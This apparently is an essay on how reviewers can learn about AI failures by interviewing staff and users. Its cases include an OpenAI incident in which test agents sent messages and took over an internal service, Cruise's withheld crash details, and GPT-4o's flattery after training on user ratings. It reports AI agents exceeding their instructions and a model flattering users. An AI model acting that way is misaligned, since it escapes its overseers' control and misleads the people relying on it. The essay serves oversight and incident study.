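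杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, summarises more of the article in Chinese. Employees told the journalists that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman wasn't closely involved. A company spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. The two employees had raised their concerns internally and received an answer, so his reply doesn't contradict their account.

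### The dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. A week later, the three wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

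OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, which he described as his job. According to Forlini, OpenAI gave him this explanation in conversation, not in writing, and didn't connect the dismissals to METR when she asked.

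The letter contains more checkable claims than OpenAI's statements, which are too general to test, perhaps because employers have legal reasons not to discuss why they dismiss people. For example, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. Korbak and colleagues write that she asked the IT department to remove her access, that the department failed to do so, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI could confirm or disprove all of this from its records. The letter's writers therefore took a bigger risk of being proved wrong, though being specific doesn't in itself make their claims more likely to be true.

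OpenAI says its policies were clear. The three say the investigation had no precedent and the company was writing its policies as it went along. Both accounts could be right, because a general ban on sharing confidential information can be clear and still leave an engineer unsure what she may tell an investigator her employer has invited in.

That uncertainty is bad for any later review, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. An employee who has to guess what is allowed will probably give the investigator short, safe answers. Before an outside investigation begins, a company should write down who may talk to the investigators, what they may show them and who settles doubtful cases, and promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules. The three employees asked for much the same thing in their letter.

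They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in November the company announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An agreement only gives assessors access to the company, and staff still have to be willing to talk to them.

### Who asked staff about their decisions

None of the published reviews of the Hugging Face incident reports an interview with the people who let the tests continue. The journalists came closest by speaking to employees about how executives had made a decision, but that decision came before the June warnings.

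| Account | People it draws on | What it adds about staff decisions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's technical report | Not stated | When staff noticed warnings, and that they advised against stopping a test | Why they gave that advice, and whom they told |
| METR's investigation | Nine OpenAI researchers | Almost nothing, because decisions were out of scope | When the researchers first knew about the message boards |
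| New York Times article | The two employees who sent the warnings, other staff and outside security researchers | Executives put the release schedule ahead of a warning | Whether those executives heard about the later alerts |
| Letter from the dismissed staff | Its three authors | The rules for dealing with METR were still developing | What anyone knew before the attack |

The letter is a little disappointing as testimony about the incident. Korbak and Balesni probably know more about the investigation than almost anyone else who is free to speak. But they wrote to defend their conduct and OpenAI's culture, and they say nothing about who knew what in June.

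An interviewer could learn a good deal in an hour from someone who was on call on 27 June. These questions follow the critical decision method described earlier:

- "What did you think was causing the alert when you first saw it?"
- "How many alerts like that had you dealt with in the past month, and how did they turn out?"
- "Who could have stopped the test, and what would have happened if they had?"
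- "Whom did you tell that the agents were sending messages, and what did they say?"

The interviewer could then ask similar questions of whoever restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. That person knew that agents had just taken control of an internal service, and must have believed the repairs were good enough. A shared document or chat thread may well record that belief, but only the person can explain how confident they were and whether the release date affected their decision.

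### Cruise: a company in which many people knew

The Cruise inquiry shows how much a review can learn when it does interview people about their decisions. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

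The next day Cruise staff met with several authorities to discuss the crash, including the federal road safety agency (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The staff didn't mention the dragging. The department said it found out later from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. Its lawyers went through more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. In a report to the companies' boards in January 2024, they concluded that more than 100 Cruise employees, some of them senior, had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials.

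According to the lawyers, the people who briefed the officials planned to rely on a video of the whole crash instead of describing it. In at least three of the meetings, a poor internet connection stopped or hampered the video, and nobody from Cruise then told the officials what they might have missed. Some of the company's leaders were also preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi, not the human driver, for the crash. Their complaint was fair about the first impact, but it distracted them from the second.

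The reviewers could have learned most of what people knew from the documents, because staff had discussed the crash on Slack overnight. The interviews were more useful for finding out what people had assumed. Someone who believes the regulator has just watched the dragging on video has no reason to mention it. Over 100 people knew about the dragging, so each could also assume that someone else had made sure the authorities understood.

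Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators, and found no evidence that Cruise's staff had intended to mislead anyone. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The written report, sent to NHTSA, left out the dragging. Companies sometimes admit things to avoid a trial, but this admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion. Reviews based on interviews are least reliable about intentions, because witnesses have good reason to remember innocent ones and few documents will contradict them.

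The inquiry was not blameless. In December 2023, before the lawyers had finished, Cruise dismissed nine executives over its response to the crash. Anyone interviewed after that knew they might lose their job. The lawyers still got a detailed account, probably because they had so many messages to compare it with, and because with 88 witnesses nobody could count on the others to keep quiet. A review of a small AI team would have neither advantage.

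### What a direct question might have changed

An official at one of the meetings could have asked, "Did the car move again after it first stopped, and where was the woman when it did?" The Cruise staff would have had to describe the dragging or lie about it. As with the iPod sellers, a direct question might have been enough to get the truth. Lying would also have been unusually risky, because other people in the room knew what had happened and the car had recorded it.

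The officials had no reason to suspect that the car had moved, so they could have asked about it only as a routine question put to every company after every crash. NHTSA did require a written account of the collision, but the request was general, and Cruise could answer it by describing the first impact. If the form had included a separate box for any movement after first contact, someone at Cruise would have had to fill it in truthfully, leave it conspicuously blank or write something false.

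Regulators and assessors could prepare similar questions for incidents involving AI agents, such as what the agents did after staff first noticed a problem, which other organisations' systems the agents reached, and which employees had seen anything similar before. The last question would have been especially useful in July 2026, because asking it requires little prior knowledge and an honest answer from OpenAI would have had to mention the internal team in May and the responders in June.

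It also helps if staff say the important fact aloud, even when the evidence is on the screen. An assessor who receives 1,300 transcripts has, in a sense, been told everything in them, just as the officials had in theory been shown the dragging. She should ask the company's staff to tell her the worst thing they know of in the transcripts. If they leave something out and she finds it later, they can't say they had already disclosed it.

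### Incidents that Anthropic found late

In August 2026, while preparing material that METR had requested, Anthropic found further incidents involving its models that its earlier scan for such incidents had missed. METR had not accused the company of hiding anything.

The same thing had happened at least twice before in a milder form. In 2025, METR's request for details led Anthropic to withdraw an assurance about how it had trained a model. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's complaint about incomplete data led OpenAI to run a broader search that turned up about a thousand more transcripts. An outsider's request could have brought out these facts in at least three ways, one of which doesn't require an outsider, so these cases don't show that such a request is enough by itself.

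An outsider may define the problem differently. A company scanning for "security incidents" will miss a case that its staff filed as a software fault, but an outsider's request for "any case where a model acted outside its instructions" might find it, because that wording is a better cue for both a search program and the memory of the engineer who has to answer.

Staff may also search harder when they expect someone to check the result. If METR later found an incident that Anthropic had left out, the omission would look bad, whereas nobody outside would hear about a gap in an internal scan. Expecting a check also seems to have made people more honest in the voting survey mentioned earlier.

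The second search may instead have found more because any first search misses things. A company that repeated its own scan with fresh staff might have found the same incidents without METR's help, and a single case can't rule this out. To test it, a company could pick half of the past year's months at random, search those again for an outside assessor and the rest again for its own use, and see whether the months searched for the assessor yield more new incidents.

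Two searches can also give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the first search finds a incidents, the second finds b, and c of them appear in both, the estimated total is

total = (a × b) / c

Suppose the first search finds 12 incidents and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The estimated total is 20. Together the searches have found 16, so about 4 are still missing. The method assumes that the second team works without seeing the first team's list, and that every incident is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the obvious incidents and miss the obscure ones, so the true total is likely to be higher than the estimate.

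Published cases probably exaggerate how well requests work. When an assessor asks for material and the company finds nothing new, nobody writes about it. A company that finds something embarrassing may also keep quiet, and Anthropic deserves some credit for not doing so. Still, a request takes an assessor very little effort, and it can uncover material that honest staff missed because they hadn't looked in the right place. Specific requests work best. A company asked only for its incident reports can forward the list it already has. An assessor will learn more by asking how staff made the list, which systems and dates they didn't search, and which engineers they never asked.

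## What users report and what they leave out

An assessor could interview every engineer at an AI company and still miss failures that only users have seen. ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users by April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But users' accounts are often incomplete, because many users hide that they use AI and many can't tell when it has given them a wrong answer.

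### Sixty per cent of students, or ninety

Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used it themselves, and about 90% said their peers did. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said students most often reported using AI zero to one day a week themselves, while their median answer about others was four to five days.

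The method assumes that people will say about their friends what they won't admit about themselves. If the students described their friends accurately, the true figure is close to 90%. Imas thinks it is that high, partly from walking to the back of a lecture room and seeing ChatGPT open on the laptops.

The researchers then showed the two figures to another group of undergraduates (98 of them, according to The Hechinger Report) and asked them to explain the gap. Many pointed to shame, saying that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the coursework alone. One thought students feared being caught and expelled.

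Others may have overestimated how much their peers use AI. One respondent thought that only a few students relied on it for coursework, and that those few made everyone else assume it was normal. In surveys about drinking, drugs and sex, students often overestimate what their peers do. The 98 explanations don't establish which account is right, because students who haven't seen their classmates' chat histories can only guess at the reason for the gap. Ling and colleagues conclude that social desirability bias is a key cause. It probably explains some of the gap, but the survey can't show how much.

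The wording of the question may also have widened the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, the 90% believed that "the average student" used AI. If 60% of students use AI, then the average student does, so 90% or even 100% of respondents could correctly answer yes. The difference in days per week is better evidence that somebody is wrong, though it doesn't show who. Asking how many of ten classmates used AI for coursework last week would be clearer, because the average answer would estimate the rate.

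A researcher whom Kapoor interviewed for the University of California had also used an indirect method, and found less cheating with AI than earlier reports had suggested. The researcher called the figure conservative, partly because students could report breaking the rules only if they knew they had done so.

Imas expects the bias to reverse in a company that wants its staff to use AI, where people who rarely use it may claim to use it a lot. Asking staff about both their own use and their colleagues' use would at least show whether they tend to overstate or understate their own.

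### A hidden tool's mistakes

Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that 57% of workers surveyed in 47 countries in the winter of 2024–25 said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. Two-thirds said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Melbourne Business School notes elsewhere that more than 32,000 workers took part. These are all admissions, so the true figures may be higher.

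People who hide their use of an AI tool can't report its mistakes. If a clerk copies a wrong figure from a chatbot into a report and her manager finds it, she will probably say that she got it wrong. The employer then records a human error, and the chatbot's developer hears nothing. As an invented example, suppose a tool gives a company's staff 100 wrong answers. They notice 40, but half of those went to people who hide their use. If the other staff report one in four of the errors they notice, the company learns about five. A ban on AI tools could lead more people to hide their use, and so reduce the number of reported errors without reducing the number of errors.

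A survey by Atlassian, which sells workplace software, found less concealment. It reports that about three in four American knowledge workers are open with managers and colleagues about using AI. Both results could be right, since someone can talk freely about using AI in general and still hide that it wrote a particular report.

People have some reason to hide their AI use. In an experiment Atlassian ran with nearly 1,000 workers, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers relied on AI less when others could see how much they used it, and did worse as a result. They were right to fear being judged, because evaluators marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations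 than for getting one answer wrong.

This penalty seems to fade where everyone uses AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) found none for programmers who disclosed AI assistance in the notes attached to their code. There, people may find it harder to admit that the AI failed. A lecturer quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) wouldn't tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because they "are in love with AI". Staff at AI companies are probably more like those colleagues than like students ashamed of using AI.

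Some people conceal AI use out of pride. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 knowledge workers (*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, 2026) and found that some saw removing the signs of AI from their work as proof of expertise. Reassuring them won't do much, because they aren't worried. Others don't think their AI use is worth mentioning. Of the 41 freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 16 would tell a client about it if asked but wouldn't volunteer it, and 3 wouldn't disclose it at all.

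A broad question can work too, if people feel safe. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, surveyed 357 doctors who used AI at work, asking open questions such as how it had changed the way they did their tasks. The researchers hadn't asked about unauthorised tools and were surprised when doctors volunteered that they were using ChatGPT on their own accounts and devices, including for second opinions on diagnoses. A polling company collected the answers, and the researchers never learned who the doctors were. Since only doctors who already used AI could take part, the survey can't show how common the practice is. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, comment that early adopters are left to test these tools "in a vacuum". A doctor who finds that a chatbot is bad at rare diseases may have nobody she can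 safely tell.

Who does the interviewing may also matter. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of shame and guilt about AI among computing students, other students did the 19 interviews because the researchers expected people to be guarded with teaching staff.

There is very little evidence on whether employees report AI failures. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. In the survey, 28% of employees said they had seen AI produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output at work. Three in ten didn't feel safe reporting such problems, while 90% of executives thought their staff were comfortable doing so. These figures are only a rough guide, because HRreview says the 2,400 respondents were in the UK, whereas Fortune (2026), describing what seems to be the same survey, says they were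 in the US, the UK and Europe.

Users also blame AI for things it didn't do. Fortune reports that 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI plans. That figure includes everything from refusing to use the tools to deliberately producing poor work to make AI look bad. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes research in which people were more likely to blame AI for workplace mistakes when their company presented it as an employee. An investigator should therefore ask to see the conversation before accepting that the AI was at fault.

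### Anthropic's automated interviews

In December, Anthropic (2025) announced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that interviews people about AI. Claude drafts an interview plan from the research goals, and human researchers edit it. Claude then talks to each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Afterwards, a researcher and Claude analyse the transcripts, and another AI tool counts how many people raised each theme.

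The first 1,250 participants came from websites where people do paid online tasks, though all had another main job. They weren't recruited as Anthropic's customers. A thousand came from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 from science. In the general group, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. A fact-checker described saying nothing when a colleague announced that they hated AI, and added, "I don't tell anyone my process". Among the creatives, 70% talked about managing what their peers thought.

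Anthropic compared the interviews with its records of how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% of people described AI's main role as helping them with a task, and 35% said it mostly did the task for them. In the usage records, the split was 47% to 49%. Anthropic suggests that people may see their use as more collaborative than it is, or may want it to sound that way. It also notes that the two groups were different people, that they may have used other companies' models, and that users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends.

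A simpler explanation is that the interview figure is a share of people and the records figure is a share of tasks. If every user collaborated with Claude on 51% of tasks and handed over the other 49%, all of them could truthfully say that they mostly collaborated. So the comparison doesn't show that anyone misreported. The interviews with creatives are better evidence of misreporting. All 125 said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many went on to acknowledge moments when they weren't. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

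That same month Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 27% worried about unreliability, the most common concern, and 11% about AI being too agreeable. The interviewer asked what people hoped for before asking what might go against those hopes, and Anthropic accepts that this order may have made the answers more positive. The interviewer never asked directly what had gone wrong, so the figures are weak evidence of how often Claude fails.

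Some people recognised a failure only afterwards. One researcher described being caught in "a large, slow hallucination", a series of confident answers that were consistent with one another but wrong. If the interview had taken place a few weeks earlier, the researcher might have described the same answers as a success. Users also have trouble judging simpler things, such as how much time AI saves them.

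A company that interviews its customers doesn't hear from those who have left, and people whom Claude badly misled are more likely to have left. People may be somewhat franker with a machine than with a human interviewer, but here the interviewer was Claude, the product they were discussing, and Anthropic would read the transcript. Claude also sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations, which researchers then checked. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of fault in its own work, it might also overlook complaints about that fault. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude*, objects that respondents to Anthropic's research choose to take part and answer inside the company's product. The post's tone is unfair, but the objection is sound, and Anthropic acknowledges much of it.

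Anthropic has since dealt with parts of the problem. It now invites a new random sample of users each month, though users still choose whether to take part. A separate survey of the general public includes people who don't use AI. Anthropic has also let three outside groups, including METR, each analyse about 250,000 conversations through a tool that protects users' privacy. The groups are allowed to publish results that are inconvenient for the company.

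The most useful change for checking testimony came in June, when Anthropic's economic report (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of up to 20 of each person's own sessions. Differences between answers and sessions therefore no longer come from comparing different people. The survey was about jobs, but the same design could test failure reports. Anthropic could ask users whether Claude had misled them in the past month, then look for wrong answers in their sessions. A sample of 20 might miss the relevant session, so checking all of a user's sessions, with permission, would help.

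### When users liked the faulty model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which shows what can happen when a company asks users only whether they are pleased. OpenAI had several sources of evidence before the launch, and it has explained what it was looking for in each.

| Source | What it could detect | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Weak maths or coding, and any behaviour that someone had written a test for | No launch test measured flattery |
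| Safety tests | Mainly harm caused by malicious users | The people at risk were ordinary users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Whether people liked the replies and how they used the model | Those who tried it seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Behaviour that felt wrong in long use | They mentioned tone and style but didn't explicitly name flattery |

OpenAI says it had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because users had responded well.

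The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable, and the trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test even if it has other faults. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first statement, which said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, a user who is told that her angry email is brilliant may give the reply a thumbs-up, send the email, and regret it a week later.

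The testers' remark looks more decisive in hindsight than it was. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had felt that an earlier one was slightly off. If they said so every time, the company could have learned very little from the remark. OpenAI also doesn't say whether anyone asked the testers to explain. Asking "Which reply first made you think so?" and "What reply did you expect?" might have produced a few examples of flattery in an afternoon, and somebody could then have written a test for it.

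OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the only evidence was people's impressions and the trial figures looked good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, explain the known limitations of each update, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment directly. The first promise is the most important, but it will depend on someone turning "it feels off" into a claim that others can check. The volunteers could easily like flattery as much as the users in the trial did, unless OpenAI asks them about particular faults.

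### Catching a failure while the evidence is fresh

Users forget most of what they ask AI. *Why nobody can tell you how they use AI*, a blog post from the research-software company Indeemo, compares opening a chat window to reaching for a light switch, because people remember little of either. Users surveyed about the past year will therefore mostly report the dramatic failures.

A diary reduces forgetting only if people write down each problem on the day it happens. In 2002 Arthur Stone and colleagues gave people with chronic pain paper diaries with hidden light sensors. The patients' entries indicated that they had filled in 90% on time, but the sensors showed that they had filled in only 11% on time. Patients with an electronic diary that prompted them and recorded the time filled in 94% on time. A diary of AI failures should therefore record the time automatically and have few questions,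 perhaps covering what the person was trying to do, the AI's answer and how they found out it was wrong. Keeping a diary may also make people check answers more carefully, which would make their failure rate atypical.

Donated chat logs don't depend on memory. In 2021 Douglas Parry and colleagues pooled studies that compared people's reports of their phone and media use with logs, and found a correlation of only about 0.38. Logs of AI conversations also contain the AI's mistakes, including ones the user never noticed. But a log can't show whether the user believed a wrong answer or acted on it, so it is best to read the log with her and ask at each point what she thought and did next. She should be able to remove private passages first, and the researcher should record how much she removed, since people may cut whatever embarrasses them. This takes perhaps an hour per person, so it suits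 dozens of users rather than thousands.

A report button in the product reaches far more people and captures the exact exchange. A thumbs-down alone doesn't distinguish a false statement from a dull one, so the leading chatbots follow it with a list of reasons that includes factual errors. To catch the failures that matter most for safety, the list should also include "it said it had done something it hadn't" and "it agreed with me when it shouldn't have". Users still can't report what they haven't noticed, and they are unlikely to report flattery while they're enjoying it. Since users discover many errors later, the product could also ask them after a few days whether the answer turned out to be right.

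These reports normally go to the developer or the employer, which may ignore them or may be the one the user is hiding from. Reporting to an outside body avoids this. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, draws heavily on news stories, so it contains few ordinary errors. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a fuller system, modelled on how security researchers report software bugs. It would have a standard form for flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a shared centre that passes each report to every developer it might affect, because models from different companies often have the same weaknesses. But an outside body can't see the developer's logs, so it may be unable to check a report that comes without a transcript.

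For a small study, I'd combine a diary with a log review, using the diary to choose which conversations to discuss and the log to correct mistakes in the diary. For a product with millions of users, a better feedback button would probably reveal more, as long as someone also reads a random sample of conversations that nobody complained about.

### An interview about a wrong dose

In an invented case, a junior doctor on a night shift prescribes the normal dose of an antibiotic to a patient who needs a lower one because of weak kidneys. A pharmacist notices after two doses, and the patient is unharmed. The doctor fills in an incident form and writes "prescribing error". She doesn't mention that she had asked about the dose on her own phone, using a chatbot the hospital hasn't approved.

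The interviewer is a pharmacist from the safety team who has no part in discipline and tells her so. He asks her to describe the night from the patient's arrival. She says she checked the dose.

"What did you check it with?" he asks. "People here use the drug handbook, the on-call pharmacist, each other, chatbots." Including chatbots in the list makes using one sound ordinary, and he doesn't assume that she did. After a pause, she says she used a chatbot.

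Before she opens her phone, he asks what she remembers of the exchange. She recalls typing in the kidney result and reading that the normal dose was fine. They then read the conversation together. Her first message gave the patient's age, weight and infection. The chatbot suggested the normal dose and advised her to check the kidneys. When she typed in the result, the chatbot wrongly replied that no change was needed. She had remembered the mistake accurately but forgotten the advice that came before it.

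He asks what made her trust the second answer. "It had brought up the kidneys itself," she says, "so I assumed it knew about them." He asks what would have made her look in the handbook instead. She says the handbook is on a ward computer that takes several minutes to log in to, and that she had four patients waiting.

Finally he asks what else she has used the chatbot for that month. They scroll back and find an answer about whether two drugs are safe together. He doubts the answer, looks it up and finds that it is wrong. She had never suspected it, so she couldn't have put it in a diary or pressed a button to report it. He phones the ward about that patient before they go on.

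With her agreement, he adds the chatbot to the incident record and keeps her original wording beside it. The hospital's form has no box for outside software, so he enters the chatbot under "Other". They remove the patients' details from both exchanges and send the exchanges to the developer.
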